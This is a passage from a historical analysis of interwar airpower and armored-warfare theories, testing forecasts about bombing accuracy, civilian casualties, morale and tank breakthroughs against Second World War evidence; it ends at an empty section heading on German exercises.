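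American bombers now reached their targets because Allied fighters had beaten the defenders, so their success does not support Walker's claim that a well-flown bomber force could not be stopped. Douhet deserves some credit for insisting that an air force must first win command of the air, though he expected it to do so mainly by bombing enemy aircraft on the ground.

Bombers that reached their targets often missed them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that, over the whole war, only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, though the figure reached 70 percent in February 1945. In 1938, British officers had expected bombs dropped from high altitude in daylight to miss by no more than 300 yards on average. If misses scatter in a bell curve around the aiming point, that average would put about 62 percent of bombs within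 1,000 feet. Cloud, smoke and gunfire accounted for much of the difference. So did defensive formations, because a formation's bombs fell over a wide area and only some of them could hit a small factory.

### The Butt report

British crews flying at night often missed their targets by miles. In August 1941 Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell and Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged an inquiry. David Butt, an official in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared 633 photographs from night raids in June and July with the crews' reports. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target. The table covers only crews who said they had attacked. It combines figures reproduced in Fandom's *Butt Report* with others from Butt's analysis.

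| Raids | Share of aircraft within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | One in ten |
| Nights with a full moon | Two in five |
| Nights with no moon | One in fifteen |

About a third of the crews that set out never claimed an attack. Of all the aircraft that set out, roughly two in nine came within five miles of the target.

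Bomber Command's staff objected that the weather had been poor and that Butt had examined only about a tenth of the flights. One officer suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over the command in 1942, later thought they gave them to their best crews, in which case Butt's figures were too favorable. Butt himself pointed out that crews had taken nearly half of the photographs at some time other than when they bombed. Even allowing for all this, one in ten was a poor result, and other evidence supported Butt's findings. On the night of October 1, 1941, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, observers reported British aircraft over 27 other places, including Chemnitz, on the far side of Germany.

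Five miles was also a very easy test. Butt's circle covers about a thousand times the area that Douhet expected one squadron to destroy, and many of the crews Butt counted as successful would have bombed open country. The prewar figure of 300 yards described how well a crew could aim at a target it could see, and left out the navigation needed to get there.

The RAF had plenty of warning that its crews navigated poorly. In two years before the war, Bomber Command pilots made 478 forced landings because they were lost. In May 1939 one of the command's group commanders reported that crews flying above cloud in daylight, working out their position from speed, heading and time, could expect to come within about fifty miles of a target. Only 9 percent of the command's flying hours in 1938 were at night. Its commander, Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, also told a committee that year that practice bombing results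 bore no relation to war conditions, and he asked for a unit to investigate. The ministry agreed, but the trials needed 25 square miles of land and civilian authorities objected to every proposed site. The unit began work in 1940.

Butt's findings led the government to invest in radio navigation and the Air Staff to plan attacks on whole towns, since crews could not hit anything smaller. According to the Government of Canada's official air force history, even an accurate reading from Gee, a radio aid introduced in 1942, placed a crew only somewhere within a diamond three to four miles long. The same history reports that on a later raid on Berlin, five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point. Because a city that size was hard to miss, the bombs still destroyed 13 industrial works and 2,115 houses.

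### Oil and transport

In the last year of the war the bombers came much closer to doing what the Tactical School had promised. Germany depended on a small number of plants that made fuel synthetically, and the Allies began attacking them in earnest in May 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey gives their output in tons a month:

| Output of the synthetic plants | Before the attacks | September 1944 | Fall |
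|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 316,000 | 17,000 | 95 percent |
| Aviation gasoline | 175,000 | 5,000 | 97 percent |

The Germans had to cut pilot training, and early in 1945 some 1,200 tanks massed against the Soviet advance in Poland could not move for lack of gasoline. The plants that made the fuel also supplied much of the nitrogen for explosives, so the army ran short of ammunition too. The instructors had described this chain of dependence.

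Shutting down Germany's oil plants took far more effort than interwar theorists had imagined. Leuna, the largest plant, was back in partial production about ten days after the first raid. Over the following year the Allies attacked it 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, 50 percent more than they dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry. This held Leuna to an average of 9 percent of capacity. Up to 350,000 people worked on repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the oil plants. The attacks succeeded because the bombers no longer faced an effective fighter force and could return each time a plant restarted.

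Attacks on transport followed a similar pattern. Raids on French rail yards and bridges helped isolate the Normandy battlefield, and from September 1944 heavy attacks on German railways and canals kept coal from reaching factories and power stations. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943. They were also losing fewer aircraft. According to the Government of Canada history, three raids on Cologne that autumn, totalling 2,031 flights, met almost no opposition, though the Allies lost 28 of the 749 bombers in a raid on Bochum.

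These results support the claim that bombing can disable an economy once the attacker controls the air and can strike the same targets repeatedly, but not the forecast that bombing would decide a war soon after it began. Allied armies had reached the German frontier before the fuel shortage became catastrophic.

### Whether forecasters could have foreseen the countermeasures

A countermeasure is any change in technology, tactics or organization that a defender makes to reduce a weapon's effect. When Baldwin claimed in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, he could have added that this held only until someone found a way to detect distant aircraft, which people were already looking for. That caveat would also have helped a government decide what to fund. It would be unfair to expect him to have predicted radar, which even Watson-Watt had not yet thought of as a defense.

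The British Air Staff had less excuse in 1939. It had spent four years building a defense meant to break up daylight bomber formations, yet some of its own plans relied on such formations getting through to the Ruhr. The Germans also had radar, which could detect aircraft at 28 kilometers in 1936 and, with an improved set, at 90 kilometers in 1938. Even without knowing this, British planners could have suspected that a country with good physicists and fast fighters might have thought of a similar defense. The RAF's organization made the mistake easier to make, because fighters and bombers had been under separate commands since 1936 and seldom trained against each other. In July 1939 Ludlow-Hewitt warned that his gunners had no real confidence in their ability to use their equipment in war.

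By 1943 the Americans already had the British losses of 1939 and the Battle of Britain to learn from. Trimble attributes their decision to go ahead to overconfidence in their technology and doctrine. The B-17 was tougher and better armed than the British bombers of 1939, so the Americans had reason to expect lower losses, but hardly as low as 5 percent.

Some airmen made the opposite mistake of treating the escort fighter's limits as permanent. The Air Ministry had held since 1923 that effective long-range fighters were impossible. In June 1941 Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, told Churchill that long-range fighters could never hold their own against short-range ones, and Churchill replied that this ruled out many options. Portal's judgment fitted the aircraft he had, but the Mustang disproved it within three years.

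The bombers' chances also depended on when they attacked. In September 1938, when the Munich crisis brought Britain close to war with Germany over Czechoslovakia, the RAF had few modern fighters and an unfinished radar chain. German bombers would have had a long flight from their own bases, but any that got past the coast would have met a much weaker defense than they did in 1940.

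## What bombing did to casualties and morale

A knock-out blow could work only if bombers reached a city and did the expected damage, its people stopped working and obeying, and their government gave in. In Britain the bombs killed far fewer people than planners had feared, though each ton wrecked more homes than they had expected. Bombing made people frightened and miserable, and it turned many Germans against the war, but most still went to work. A few governments surrendered soon after heavy air attacks, but all of them were already losing the war in other ways.

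### Casualties in Britain

In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of his official history, Titmuss estimated that about 71,000 metric tons of bombs, flying bombs and rockets fell on the United Kingdom. They killed about 60,000 civilians, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence had assumed that bombing would kill ten times as many people within sixty days.

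| | Sixty-day forecast of 1937 | Whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 71,000 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 4.2 |
| Share of casualties who died | One in three | One in five |
| Deaths | 600,000 | 60,000 |

Britain received about twice the tonnage in the sixty-day forecast, so the planners did not overestimate deaths by expecting too many bombs in total. But they expected the bombs to fall much faster than they did. The Air Staff thought the Germans might drop nearly 10,000 tons on London in the first fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the whole war. The most the Germans claimed to have dropped in one day was 1,184 tons, in April 1941, about a third of what the Air Staff had feared for the first day. The pace matters for the later steps because Douhet had argued that nations recover when the blows come slowly.

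Planners expected 50 casualties per ton of bombs in densely populated areas, but many bombs fell on small towns and open country. For a fairer comparison, Titmuss looked at night raids on large British cities, where a ton of high explosive caused between 15 and 20 casualties, including four or five deaths. The rate was 16.3 in the London region in early 1941 and 15.9 in Birmingham. Planners overestimated the effect of a ton on a city about threefold. The rest of the gap between 50 and the observed 4.2, roughly another factor of four, comes from bombs that landed in less crowded places.

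Titmuss thought the threefold error was too large to explain on technical grounds alone. Daylight raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids. Planners had expected the Germans to come by day but had based their casualty rate on night raids. Titmuss attributed part of the error to shelters and evacuation. The rate also varied greatly with crowding. Within the London region, it rose from 2.9 casualties per ton where fewer than five people lived on an acre to about 20 where more than forty did, still well below the planners' figure of 50.

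Planners had decided not to use the British average for the First World War, 16 casualties a ton, but that figure falls inside Titmuss's range for large cities. The match was mostly luck, because the old average covered the whole country. Planners were right that a ton of bombs would cause more casualties in a crowded city than in the country at large, but they did not foresee that the rate would fall everywhere in the Second World War. It fell from 16 to 4.2 nationally and from 52 to about 16 in night raids on London, so the old national rate matched the new city rate. Barcelona's rate of 17.2 casualties a ton was better evidence, because it came from a crowded city under modern bombs.

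### Homes

Planners made the opposite mistake about houses, underestimating how much damage each ton of bombs would do. The government had expected a year of air attack at 600 tons a day, or 219,000 tons in total, to destroy at least 500,000 houses and substantially damage another one to two million. Britain received a third of that tonnage over the whole war, but the attacks destroyed 222,000 houses and damaged about 3.5 million more, affecting two houses in every seven.

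In a built-up area, a ton of high explosive destroyed about ten houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. It left 80 people temporarily homeless, and another 35 lost their homes permanently. In a separate calculation, Titmuss also found that the raids bombed 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily, and the scale of the problem had surprised the authorities.

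In June 1940 the physicist J.D. Bernal and his colleague F. Garwood forecast what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, using Coventry as their example. A government book later claimed that the great raid on Coventry had "exactly confirmed" their estimate of damage and casualties. Titmuss found that only 330 bombers had taken part and that they had dropped half the bombs the forecast assumed. If the damage did match the estimate, each bomb did about twice as much damage as they had forecast. The forecast also drew no attention to how many houses would be damaged or where the homeless would go.

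Titmuss thought that visions of panic and mutilation had hidden the "plain and humdrum problems" of keeping families and cities going. The war also caused deaths that nobody had forecast, such as those of people who fell in the blackout and babies who suffocated in crowded, makeshift beds. Over three war years, Titmuss counted about 6,500 more fatal accidents than in peacetime among children and people over 65 in England and Wales.

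### How British civilians behaved

Before the war, leading psychiatrists had expected civilians to cope worse than soldiers, who had training and discipline. In *Argument of Strain*, the next chapter of the history, Titmuss compared this forecast with the records. Fewer patients with neurotic illnesses came to hospitals and clinics during the raids of 1940–41 than before. In a sample of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists linked only about 3 percent to air raids, and at least a third of those patients had a history of psychiatric trouble. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its prewar average, but this is weak evidence about bombing because suicide usually falls in wartime, and it fell even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland during the First World War.

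Attendance at work is a better test, because the forecast was partly about whether people would keep working. The Ministry of Home Security found that absence for personal reasons depended closely on house damage and on nothing else of importance. Workers who lost their homes for good missed about six days on average. In the spring of 1941, thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and the towns around Liverpool left each evening to sleep in the countryside. Officials worried about this "trekking", but trekkers whose homes were not seriously damaged missed no more work than their neighbors who stayed.

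Londoners crowded into the Tube, as they had in 1917. At the peak, in the autumn of 1940, about one in seven slept in a station or public shelter. By November, six in ten were sleeping at home without using even a garden shelter.

More people left London in expectation of bombing than left during it. Greater London lost 1.44 million people, or 17 percent of its population, between the middle of 1939 and the end of that September. In the year from mid-1940, which included the whole of the Blitz, it lost 914,000, or 12 percent. Some of the most frightened people had presumably left in 1939 and stayed away, so those still in London in 1940 may have been hardier.

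Titmuss assumed that there was still a great deal of private fear, and his explanation of why it so seldom stopped people working is openly speculative. He thought shelters, evacuation and trekking made the raids easier to bear because people knew they could leave, even if they never did. He also thought it helped that families stayed together, that many people who had been unemployed in the 1930s now had useful work, and that the privileged were seen to share the danger. Haldane had named this last condition before the war and doubted that Britain would meet it. Titmuss's account fits the facts, but it is untested because he had no city without these advantages for comparison.

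Later historians challenged the picture of general resilience. In *Air raids and the crowd*, Jones (2016) reports that Angus Calder saw evidence of fear and paranoia "bordering on panic" in 1940, and that Clive Ponting attributed much of the "Blitz spirit" to propaganda and censorship. Tom Harrisson argued in 1941 that doctors were missing an epidemic because traumatized people simply went to bed. *Citizens at war* (Rhodes, 2015), a report of a talk by Jones, gives examples of both fear and resilience. Thousands of people lived in squalor in railway tunnels at Ramsgate, and many refused to come out until troops cleared them. But a doctor who treated 40 casualties after a bomb hit Bank station in London found no hysterical patients. Jones pointed out that anyone can find examples of either reaction in a war this long.

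In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and Wessely (2004) reviewed contemporary assessments and medical literature and found little evidence of an appreciable rise in admissions for mental illness. They left open whether more people developed physical complaints with no clear physical cause, such as indigestion, and noted that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. Clinic figures therefore probably undercount distress. Harrisson's hidden patients would weaken the claim that British civilians stayed well, but they would do little to support the claim that civilians would stop work in large numbers, because a stoppage on that scale would have been evident in the factories.

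A more serious objection is that Britain never received the blow the theorists had described. *Public Panic and Morale* attributes part of the public's resilience to the Germans' inability to deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area. Raids killed about 0.3 percent of London's population, and about 0.5 percent in Plymouth and Coventry, which were among the worst-hit towns. British behavior is strong evidence against the officials who expected panic after a few raids, but weaker evidence against a forecast about much heavier attack, which has to be tested with evidence from Germany.

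### What interviewers found in Germany

Rhodes reports that air raids killed almost 6 percent of Hamburg's population, more than ten times the share in Coventry. The fullest evidence on how Germans reacted to bombing is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). The Survey estimated that bombing killed 305,000 German civilians and wounded 780,000. These totals leave out police, soldiers, foreign workers and concentration camp prisoners, so the full toll was higher, though still well short of the several million casualties that people had generally expected.

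In June and July 1945 the survey's staff interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 communities in the American, British and French zones. Some of these communities had received no bombs and others nearly 50,000 tons. The interviewers asked a third of the people in bombed communities directly about air raids. Everyone else answered general questions about the war, in which bombing came up only near the end, so they did not know what the study was for. The researchers could compare this group's answers across communities with different amounts of bombing.

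| Average weight of bombs on the town | Had been willing to accept unconditional surrender | Believed leaders wanted what was best for them | Average days off work in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 62% | 17 |
| 500 tons | 54% | 52% | 22 |
| 6,000 tons | 59% | 44% | 21 |
| 30,000 tons | 59% | 48% | 24 |

People in bombed towns had lower morale than people elsewhere, but beyond a certain point more bombs made little difference. People in towns that received 30,000 tons were no more ready to surrender than people in towns that received a fifth as much, and they trusted the leadership slightly more. The survey's researchers suggested that many of the people with the lowest morale had left the worst-hit cities, and that heavy bombing made those who stayed apathetic rather than rebellious. Either explanation would count against Douhet's theory, which depended on the heaviest bombing having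 the most dramatic effect.

Political belief affected morale more than bombing did. Committed Nazis in heavily bombed towns had higher morale than non-Nazis in unbombed towns.

The study has weaknesses. Germans were answering their conquerors' questions a few weeks after losing the war, and had good reason to say they had long been tired of it. The researchers knew this, and put more weight on differences between towns than on the percentages. But the heavily bombed towns were mostly big industrial cities, whose people may have thought differently about the regime before the first raid. The comparison may also understate the effect of bombing, because people in unbombed towns took in evacuees and expected to be bombed too. In those unbombed towns, 88 percent of respondents named bombing as the hardest thing for civilians in the war.

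Other evidence supports the main finding. The survey also used about 2,200 captured letters, as well as secret reports on public opinion that Nazi officials wrote for their superiors. A report from the Munich region in March 1944 described morale as the lowest since the war began.

The survey's researchers found little evidence for the common claim that bombing stiffened German resolve. In 500 interviews that they assessed as a whole, they found no case in which bombing had raised morale permanently, and a temporary rise in only 2 percent. About a third of Germans blamed the Allies for the raids, and the share was nearly the same in unbombed towns as in the most heavily bombed ones. Some of the others may have blamed the Allies too but been too polite to tell their interviewers. But the secret reports don't show Germans drawing together either. When bombs fell on Berlin in January 1943, an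 intelligence report from Krefeld, in the Rhineland, described "especially great satisfaction" that the loud-mouthed Berliners had been bombed again.

### Why low morale rarely became resistance

By the beginning of 1944, about three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Germany nevertheless fought on for another sixteen months, and its factories delivered more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year of the war.

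The clearest change in behavior was that people missed more work. At the Ford plant in Cologne, which was only slightly damaged, the share of planned hours lost rose from 7 percent in 1939 to 28 percent in 1944. The increase closely followed the bombing of the city. Bombing was not the only cause of absence in Germany, however. A Siemens plant in Munich reported 15 percent of its workers absent at all times in March 1941, when bombs had hardly touched the region. Across German industry in September 1944, employers attributed only about 4 percent of planned hours lost to air raids. These absences slowed production but did not amount to the collapse that theorists had forecast.

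Fear of the police, along with habits of obedience, kept most people from going further. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested roughly one German adult in 1,200 for political or religious offenses, and death sentences rose from 99 in 1939 to 5,336 in 1943. Bombing had mixed effects on the opposition. Communist and Social Democratic organizers said that raids made people more willing to listen to them, and deserters could hide in the ruins. But an opponent of the regime in Hannover recalled that people were too busy looking after their families to prepare a revolution. The heavy raids on Berlin in the winter of 1943–44 hurried the officers and officials who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but they were a small group of insiders and their attempt failed.

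Public order and work did break down in the last months of the war, and the survey's researchers attributed this partly to bombing. By then Allied armies were taking German territory and the economy was collapsing, so nobody can say what bombing would have done alone. The researchers also speculated that the Allies could have had a greater effect on morale, "perhaps even crucial", by spreading lighter raids over more towns. Their data support a greater effect but not a crucial one, because even if gloom had been more widespread, people would still have been under the same police control.

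The bombing of Hamburg in July 1943 was the closest Europe came to the attack Douhet had imagined. The raiders largely overcame the defenses and burned much of the city within days. Evacuees as far away as Würzburg told people that half a million had died, more than ten times the true figure. One local informant said that 50,000 to 60,000 workers left and never came back, although the law required them to return. Flight, rumor and terror followed as predicted, but there was no uprising, and the government stayed in power for another 21 months.

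### Rotterdam, Italy and Japan

Some cases support the theory better than Britain or Germany do. On May 14, 1940, German bombers burned out the center of Rotterdam, killing about a thousand people and leaving some 80,000 homeless. The Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and the Dutch commander surrendered that evening. This is very close to how quickly the theory expected a knock-out blow to work. But the Germans had invaded four days earlier, their tanks had reached the southern side of Rotterdam, and the queen and her ministers had already left for London. The raid and the threat probably brought the surrender forward, and may have spared the Germans heavy losses in a fight for the remaining cities, but the country could not have held out for long anyway. A general decided to surrender on the Dutch public's behalf, without the public forcing him to.

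Italy fits the theory's account of civilians better. Heavy raids on the northern cities in late 1942 drove many people out, and in March 1943 workers in Turin and Milan went on strike, partly to demand that everyone receive the allowance paid to evacuees. Low morale had turned into open defiance of a police state. Allied bombers hit Rome on July 19, and six days later the king dismissed Mussolini. His successors signed an armistice in September. However, prices and food shortages also helped cause the strikes, the Italian army had suffered disasters in Russia and North Africa, and Allied troops had landed in Sicily nine days before the raid on Rome. Bombing very likely weakened the regime, but the king and leading Fascists removed Mussolini after three years of war and an invasion.

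Japan suffered most. In one night in March 1945, about 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs killed at least 80,000 people in Tokyo. That is nearly 50 deaths a ton, almost three times the rate British planners had assumed. Their rate was much too high for explosives dropped on British cities, but too low for fire in a crowded city built largely of wood. Whether the claim about casualties held therefore depended on the type of bomb and the type of city, neither of which was part of the official figure.

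The *U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey Summary Report* on the Pacific war estimates that 8.5 million people, about a quarter of Japan's urban population, fled or were evacuated from the cities. Plung (2023), in *The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II*, puts the number of evacuees above 10 million. When the survey's staff interviewed civilians after the surrender, 64 percent said they had reached a point where they felt personally unable to go on with the war. The largest group of these blamed air attack, a quarter blamed shortages, and fewer than a tenth blamed military defeats. As in Germany, these answers should be discounted somewhat because people gave them to an occupying power. The government still fought on for five months after the Tokyo raid.

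Japan surrendered nine days after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. This might support Douhet's general idea that a sudden, overwhelming attack on cities can make a government give up without an invasion, though it cannot vindicate his figures for the weapons of the 1920s. The case is fairly strong, since Japan surrendered within days of the attacks and before American troops had landed on its main islands. But the Soviet Union had declared war two days after Hiroshima, Japan had lost its navy, and a blockade had cut off most of the country's fuel and much of its food. Historians still disagree about which of these pressures most influenced Japan's leaders.

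The surrender also did not happen the way Douhet had described. Japanese civilians were exhausted but did not rise up. Their leaders were still divided after the second atomic bomb, and the emperor made the decision to surrender. Japan is therefore some evidence that bombing can produce a surrender, but not that it does so by making the public revolt.

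## The case for armored breakthrough and its peacetime trials

Armies could test claims about tanks in peacetime by sending a tank brigade across a training area and counting the breakdowns. Bomber advocates had no equivalent test, because no government could bomb a city to find out whether its people would rebel. Tank advocates also had evidence from two real battles. By the mid-1930s they had good grounds for expecting armored breakthroughs, but the same evidence contradicted their claim that tanks could manage with little help from infantry and artillery.

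The argument for a breakthrough runs as follows:

1. The attacker secretly concentrates tanks on a short stretch of front.
2. The tanks pierce the defended zone, which may be several miles deep.
3. Mobile forces drive through the gap.
4. They overrun headquarters, guns and supplies, so that enemy commanders lose control.
5. They keep moving faster than the defender can bring up reserves and form a new line.

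The outcome of a breakthrough depends on a race between the attacker's mobile forces and the defender's reserves. On the Western Front the defender usually won because his reserves came by rail, while the attackers walked across ground their own guns had torn up.

### Cambrai and Amiens

On November 20, 1917, the British used 476 tanks at Cambrai. According to the Western Front Association's *General J.F.C. Fuller*, the dry, chalky ground seemed ideal for them. The tanks crushed the barbed wire, so the British did not need a long preliminary bombardment that would have warned the Germans. Fuller records an advance of 10,000 yards in twelve hours, a distance that had taken three months at the Third Battle of Ypres. Cambrai was strong evidence for concentrating tanks to pierce the enemy line.

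The battle was also evidence that piercing a front is not enough. The Germans had already blown up the bridge at Masnières, and a tank that tried to cross on the wreckage ended up in the water. By four in the afternoon the Tank Corps had no reserves left and its crews were exhausted. In a letter that Fuller reprinted, an infantry officer described one battalion receiving orders to attack five different objectives and then orders canceling them. The officer suggested putting a senior staff officer in a tank near the front to make quick decisions. The attackers had averaged about half a mile an hour, which gave the Germans time to bring up troops. Ten days later the Germans counterattacked and broke into the southern side of the British salient.

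At Amiens on August 8, 1918, the British got 415 of their 420 fighting tanks into action and advanced as far as seven and a half miles. Fuller's figures show that they could not sustain this.

| Day | Tanks in action | Put out of action or hit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 8 | 415 | 100 | 24% |
| August 9 | 145 | 39 | 27% |
| August 10 | 67 | 30 | 45% |

Many tanks missed the second day because heat and distance had worn out their crews, and the corps had few replacements. The faster Whippet tanks, meant to exploit the gap, had to work with horsed cavalry. Fuller called the result on August 9 disappointing because the cavalry had kept the Whippets too long at brigade headquarters.

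Armored cars provided the best evidence that a raid could disrupt enemy command. On the first day at Amiens, tanks towed a battalion of them across the trenches. The cars drove through the British barrage, shot at German troops eating dinner, and reached a corps headquarters at Framerville, where their crews raised an Australian flag over the house the German commander had just left. More than half the cars were out of action by evening, though none of the crewmen were seriously hurt. The raid caused panic, but it didn't paralyze the German army, which resisted more stubbornly two days later.

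Fuller wanted the Tank Corps to have a future, so his praise for it needs discounting. His figures for losses and exhaustion are more believable, since they weaken his case.

### Four plans for winning the race

Fuller had finished his own plan, Plan 1919, in May 1918. He wanted to slow the defender by attacking the officers who would send the reserves. By his count, German army headquarters lay on average about 18 miles behind the line. The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg* describes an offensive on a 90-mile front, with about 800 medium tanks driving straight at German headquarters. Heavy tanks, infantry and artillery would then attack the disorganized front, and another force would pursue.

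The least secure part of Plan 1919 was its first assumption, that its tank would perform, because that tank did not yet exist. According to History of War's *Medium D tank*, it needed a speed of 20 miles an hour, almost three times that of the fastest British tank in service. At that speed it could reach an army headquarters in under an hour, while a Whippet would need more than two. Designers never got the new tank ready for production, and the army canceled it after the war.

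In his 1920 book, Fuller imagined a similar attack taking place in 1923. Tanks moving at night or through smoke would capture the enemy's headquarters, and the troops, left without orders, would stand still or panic. He compared them to a boxer whose brain has stopped working. But units sometimes fight on without orders, and the comparison was no reason to think that most would stop.

Liddell Hart (1921), in *The "Man-in-the-Dark" Theory of Infantry Tactics*, asked how an attacker could keep advancing through one defensive position after another. Leading troops who rush through a narrow gap can be cut off, and reserves will jam behind them, but stopping to widen the gap gives the enemy time to recover. His answer was the "expanding torrent," in which the unit that finds a gap keeps going while units stuck on either side send their own reserves through it to attack the defenders from the flank.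 Fresh units from the rear then pass through, spread out and take over the front of those still held up. The breach therefore widens as the attack goes deeper.

This system was originally for infantry, from platoon to brigade. In the lecture, fast tanks mainly take over the pursuit. Liddell Hart told units not to press on until they had cleared the enemy from their own sector or arranged for someone else to do so, which was cautious by the standards of later tank enthusiasts. The comparison with water explains the method clearly, but it isn't evidence that tired soldiers under fire could carry it out.

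Soviet deep operations started from a different problem. Vladimir Triandafillov, a staff officer who died in 1931, expected a large industrial state to replace a beaten army, so he thought victory would take a series of linked offensives. Tukhachevsky and others developed the tactics, and the Red Army adopted them in its 1936 field regulations. Rifle divisions, massed artillery and supporting tanks would break the front while aircraft, long-range guns and paratroops attacked reserves and headquarters far behind it to keep reinforcements from reaching the gap. Mechanized corps and cavalry would then drive through. The plan required a huge amount of equipment, and commanders who could coordinate all these forces.

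The German panzer division of 1935 combined a tank brigade, infantry in trucks and on motorcycles, motorized artillery, antitank guns, engineers, and reconnaissance and signals units in a single formation. The supporting troops could keep up with the tanks, so the division could break through a front and keep going without waiting for another force to take over the advance.

*The German Armored Army* (1942), published by the US War Department's Military Intelligence Service, argued that the Allies had used tanks only to break through a front, whereas German generals saw that tanks could stop the enemy from forming a new one. That is unfair to Fuller, whose plan was about what happened beyond the front. The Military Intelligence Service based its text on a study the French General Staff made just after its defeat in 1940, and beaten officers had some reason to present the German idea as new.

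| Plan | Who breaks the front | How it beats the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1919 | Heavy tanks, infantry and artillery | Medium tanks attack headquarters first |
| Expanding torrent | Infantry that finds a gap | Fresh units keep taking over the lead |
| Deep operations | Rifle divisions, artillery and supporting tanks | Aircraft, guns and paratroops strike the rear while mechanized corps advance |
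| Panzer division | Tanks with their own infantry, guns and engineers | The same division keeps going |

All four plans relied on infantry and artillery, including Fuller's of 1918.

### The claim that tanks would replace other arms

In the 1920s Fuller and Liddell Hart argued that tanks would take over most of the work of infantry, artillery and cavalry. Fuller calculated that six men in a tank could fire 300 rounds a minute, as many as 30 riflemen, and suffer hardly any losses from rifle fire. He concluded that the infantryman had to get into a tank. In 1924 Liddell Hart wrote that the tank would "swallow" the infantryman, the field gunner and the engineer. By 1932 Fuller was calling the tank the "master-weapon," around which an army should build its organization and tactics (Coroalles 1988).

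Fuller's calculation compares only volume of fire. It leaves out searching houses, holding ground at night and finding a hidden gun before it shoots, and his own history showed how much these mattered. At Flesquières, during the Battle of Cambrai, the tanks got ahead of the infantry, and German field guns hit many of them as they came over a ridge. German machine gunners in the ruins then held up the infantry until nightfall. Three days later, 23 tanks entered the village of Fontaine-Notre-Dame ahead of their infantry. Germans dropped bombs on them from upstairs, and the surviving tanks withdrew after dark.

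On August 9, during the Battle of Amiens, 13 tanks fought around Framerville while riflemen close by shot at the German gunners, and only one tank (8 percent) was hit. The next day, 43 tanks attacked farther south in daylight without smoke, and 23 (53 percent) were hit. Ground and resistance differed between the two fights, but the gap in hit rates is large. Fuller credited the infantry for the light losses at Framerville.

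Advocates of armored breakthrough also promised that it would save money. Kuo (2021) argues in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* that the British Army gambled on tanks because it had too many duties and too few resources. It shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice, while the empire it policed had grown. Fuller promised that one mechanized division would be worth at least four ordinary ones in a major war. Kuo shows convincingly that the army moved toward formations made up almost entirely of tanks. Whether a shortage of money caused this is less certain, because his main comparison is with one other army, Germany's, which differed in many other ways.

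### Britain's trials

In 1927 the British formed the Experimental Mechanized Force, the first fully mechanized combat brigade. In that year's main exercise, the force had to seize high ground before an infantry division and a horsed cavalry brigade could stop it. The infantry marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same division, now with some tanks, armored cars, cavalry and extra artillery, held the renamed Experimental Armored Force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.

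Equipment problems and the design of the exercises limit what these results show. Many of the medium tanks broke down even on short trips. The army couldn't afford enough suitable vehicles, and a single experimental tank could cost more than the whole annual budget for tank experiments. John Burnett-Stuart, the general directing the exercises, admitted that the 1928 program for the armored force was "deliberately planned to bring out its limitations." That was a sensible way to learn where the force needed help, but it made the exercises a poor basis for estimating how often the force would win.

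The results of the trials depended heavily on the umpires, the officers who decided which units had been destroyed. Soldiers waved colored flags to represent antitank guns, and the umpires had to guess how many tanks those guns would stop. Liddell Hart complained that flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave," while real guns with their tractors and ammunition were expensive. His complaint about the flags was fair, but he wrongly predicted that no infantry division could have enough guns to protect itself all around. By 1939 a German infantry division had about 70.

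The failures did little to change tank enthusiasts' minds. Liddell Hart called reasoning "the cheapest form of experiment" and concluded from the 1928 exercises that armored and unarmored vehicles should not serve together. George Milne, the head of the army, had told the force in 1927 that it was working on the right lines. But the force's own commander warned that mechanized formations were vulnerable to artillery and antitank guns. A general staff memorandum criticized attacks made without first securing covering fire against those guns.

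Radio removed one obstacle to armored breakthrough by letting a commander redirect tanks spread across miles of country, which he could not do with flags or messengers. *War Thrills*, a 1929 newspaper report, describes about 100 tanks on Salisbury Plain taking orders by wireless telephone in a mock battle. Simple crystal sets soon let a commander maneuver a whole tank brigade. In *Control in Warfare* (1933), Liddell Hart welcomed the autogiro, an aircraft with a rotor, as a flying staff car from which a commander could watch the battle. Radio mattered more in the end, but both inventions addressed the confusion that had wasted the first day's success at Cambrai.

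The last big British trial came in 1934. George Lindsay, a senior tank officer, wanted a division that combined all arms, while Percy Hobart, who commanded the Tank Brigade, preferred tanks operating almost alone. For the exercise, they agreed to combine the brigade with motorized infantry, artillery and other troops under Lindsay's command. This force had three days to get through an infantry division's lines and destroy supply and command centers. The infantry division sent motorized units behind Lindsay's force and blocked its retreat with mines and antitank guns, and the umpires judged his force beaten.

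According to Kuo, the Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership and then favored Hobart's idea. But the exercise had tested an improvised force, a new commander, a difficult task and the umpires' rules all at once, so it could not show that mixing arms was the mistake. More practice might have fixed the poor coordination. Instead, the share of infantry and artillery in British armored divisions shrank during the later 1930s. The final prewar model had one infantry battalion, and four later became standard, partly because of the desert war.

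### German schools and exercises

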